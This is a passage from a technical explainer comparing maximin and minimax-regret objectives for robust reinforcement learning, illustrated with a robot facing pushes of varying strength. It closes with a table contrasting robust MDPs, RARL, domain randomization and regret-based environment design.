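Such shifts can arise by accident. In Anderson and Zachary's example, a planner decides how much electricity generation Britain needs, and in one scenario homes switch to hydrogen heating. The hydrogen network costs the same whatever the planner builds, but that cost could make this scenario the most expensive and so determine the worst-case decision about power stations. The cost, which is also hard to estimate, cancels out when regret is calculated.

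Regret does depend on the scale of returns, however. If a longer time limit doubled all returns without pushes, steady's largest regret would rise to 50 while sprint's stayed at 40, so minimax regret would switch to sprint, while maximin would still pick brace. A designer who uses regret therefore has to make sure that a point is worth the same in every environment, although the baseline return can differ between environments.

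### Adding a policy that nobody chooses

Now suppose the robot has a fourth policy, lunge, which returns 140 without pushes and 0 otherwise. The best achievable return without pushes rises from 100 to 140, and the regrets become:

| Policy | No pushes | Light | Moderate | Extreme | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 40 | 0 | 40 | 5 | 40 |
| Steady | 65 | 25 | 0 | 3 | 65 |
| Brace | 110 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 110 |
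| Lunge | 0 | 90 | 60 | 5 | 90 |

With lunge available, the choice under minimax regret changes from steady to sprint, although their returns are unchanged and lunge is not chosen. The same happens whenever lunge's return without pushes is between 115 and 190. Below that range the choice remains steady, and above it lunge has the smallest maximum regret. The choice is still brace under maximin and sprint under the average, because both criteria score each policy only by its own returns.

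This menu dependence, the standard objection to minimax regret, violates an axiom called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, traces the objection to Chernoff, who argued in 1954 that an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that, as a formal consequence, a fixed ranking of actions can represent maximin, whereas regret needs a rule that specifies the choice for each menu separately.

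Anderson and Zachary show that any option that is the sole best one in some scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitable extra option. In the original push table, adding a policy that returns 80 under extreme pushes and 0 otherwise would make brace the minimax-regret choice, with a largest regret of 75, compared with 78 for steady and 80 for sprint. Anderson and Zachary worry that firms bidding for public projects could exploit this by submitting artificial bids. In reinforcement learning, a simulator bug could have a similar effect. If PAIRED's antagonist found a bug that let it return 140 on unpushed floors, the adversary's reward would favor continuing to send the protagonist there.

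Another difficulty is that comparing policies in pairs by largest regret can produce a cycle. Suppose that in the same three environments, policy A returns 3, 3, 0, policy B returns 1, 4, 1, and policy C returns 2, 2, 2. If regret is measured against the better policy of the pair in each environment, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The winner of a knockout tournament between saved policies would then depend on the order of the matches.

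Defenders reply that the axiom itself needs justification. Manski cites Sen's 1993 argument that such axioms cannot be judged apart from the context of the decision. Manski adds that the effect on outcomes is what matters, and that minimax regret never forces the choice of a dominated option, meaning one that is never better than some other option and is sometimes worse. Steady does not dominate sprint, for instance, because sprint is still 25 points better without pushes. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further and treats violations of the axiom as a distinguishing feature of a chooser who lacks probabilities.

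Minimax regret does satisfy a weaker axiom. If an added policy does not beat the best existing policy in any environment, V* stays the same, so the choice among the existing policies does too. For example, adding a policy that returned 99 without pushes and 0 otherwise would not change that choice. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) includes a condition of this kind in its axioms for minimax regret.

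Full independence also has drawbacks. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with at least three options, any continuous rule based on regrets that satisfies the axiom amounts to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities. In the push table, sprint has the lowest average regret as well as the highest average return. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) describes a different set of axioms, by Arrow and Hurwicz, which rules out both averaging and minimax regret and leaves rules that depend only on each option's best and worst outcomes. Such a rule is consistent, but it would ignore the 40 points by which steady beats sprint under moderate pushes, which an engineer would want to take into account.

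The reply is convincing if lunge is a policy a real robot could use. In that case, steady gives up much more on calm floors than anyone had realized, because a return of 140 is possible there. Lunge is also useful if the agent can randomize, because the best mixture uses sprint 41 per cent of the time, steady 28 per cent and lunge 31 per cent, with a worst regret of about 34.8. The reply fails if the 140 comes from a simulator bug, since no real robot could achieve it.

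### When the two objectives agree

Maximin guarantees a fixed minimum return, so brace returns at least 5 whatever the pushes. Minimax regret guarantees a minimum that depends on the best return achievable in each environment, so steady returns at least V*(θ) − 25, which is 75, 65, 35 and −20 across the four environments. This guarantee is strong without pushes but useless under extreme ones, because −20 is lower than any return in the table.

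Neither promise implies the other without some knowledge of V*. Let L(π) be the lowest return of policy π and R(π) its largest regret, and suppose that V* lies between m and M in every environment. In the environment where π earns L(π), its regret is at least m − L(π). In no environment can its regret exceed M − L(π). Therefore

m ≤ L(π) + R(π) ≤ M

If the best achievable return is the same everywhere, m equals M and the sum is constant, so the policy with the highest worst-case return also has the smallest maximum regret. Manski gives this as the main case in which the two objectives are equivalent. They can also pick the same policy when V* varies. When extreme pushes are excluded, V* still ranges from 60 to 100, and both objectives pick steady.

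The inequality also limits how much the two objectives can disagree when V* varies. The maximin policy's largest regret is at most M − m above the smallest achievable, and the minimax-regret policy's lowest return is at most M − m below the highest achievable. In the push table this limit is 95, too loose to be useful. If V* varied by only 5 points, the choice of objective would hardly matter, and the planner could use maximin, which is usually easier to compute.

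The objectives also differ in how much they favor gathering information. Suppose a policy with memory gives up one point of return to test the strength of the pushes, then switches to the best of the three original policies. Its returns are 99, 89, 59 and 4. Its regret is 1 everywhere, so it is the best choice under minimax regret, and it also has the highest average return. Brace is still the best choice under maximin, because testing only lowers the return under extreme pushes from 5 to 4. Manski reports a similar complaint by Savage, that under maximin no amount of relevant experimentation might change what someone does. In a choice between two medical treatments with trial data available, the maximin choice does not depend on the data.

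### Which promise suits which task

An absolute floor on return is the right requirement when harm begins at a known level, whatever the alternatives were. Suppose a return below 4 means that the robot has fallen on someone. Under extreme pushes, steady breaks this limit and brace does not, so steady is unacceptable even though its return is only 3 points below the best achievable. Limits on contact force or data centre temperature work the same way. The Delft slides recommend Wald's rule to people in charge of health, security or safety.

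The field of application doesn't determine which objective to use, though. Rigter and colleagues recommend planning for minimax regret in medicine, where regulators have to examine a policy before anyone uses it. Both recommendations can be right, because a maximum safe dose is an absolute limit, but doctors should not choose everyone else's treatment based on a patient who would do badly under every treatment.

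Regret is the better objective when environments differ widely in difficulty and no return counts as a disaster. Mazes and rough terrain are typical cases, especially if some are impossible. If the task clearly separates success from failure, minimax regret can also guarantee success wherever it is possible, under the conditions of Dennis and colleagues' theorem. Savage's rule is suggested in the Delft slides for elected officials who may have to justify a decision afterwards. Anderson and Zachary report that Britain's National Grid uses it to help choose which network reinforcements to start. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of environment design may be unnecessary if the designer has an accurate model of the test environment or can list the important cases.

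A designer can also combine the two demands by first excluding policies that break a safety limit and then minimizing regret among the rest. In the push table, a limit of 2 selects steady, a limit of 4 leaves only brace, and a limit of 6 excludes every policy. Maximin would still select brace in that last case, but the sensible response would be to keep the robot away from extreme pushes.

### The four approaches side by side

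The table compares the approaches as their designers introduced them, with replay included under regret-based environment design.

| | Robust MDPs | RARL | Active domain randomization | Regret-based environment design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the adversary controls, and when** | Transition probabilities, at each state or each state and action | Forces on the robot, at every time step | Constants such as friction, before each episode | Features such as walls or terrain, usually before each episode |
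| **Objective** | Highest worst-case return | Highest worst-case return | Agent: return in the proposed settings. Samplers: behaviour unlike that in the reference environment | Smallest worst-case regret |
| **What people must specify** | The set of possible transition probabilities | Where forces act and how large they can be | Parameter ranges without impossible settings, and a reference environment | The range of possible environments, and a way to generate and score them |
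| **Guarantee and conditions** | A fixed floor, if the true probabilities lie in the set and the planner solves the problem exactly | A fixed floor under the permitted forces, if training reaches equilibrium | None | The smallest possible worst-case regret, if training reaches equilibrium and the adversary or replay finds the highest regret |
| **Computational cost** | Efficient for standard rectangular sets, but impractical for large continuous tasks | Training a second policy | About twice the simulation, plus training the samplers and discriminator | A second agent and an adversary for PAIRED; extra scoring episodes for replay |
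| **Main failure** | One hopeless model makes the policy too cautious | The adversary overpowers the agent, or the agent overfits to it | The samplers collapse onto impossible settings | Poor regret estimates, or training stuck where regret cannot fall |
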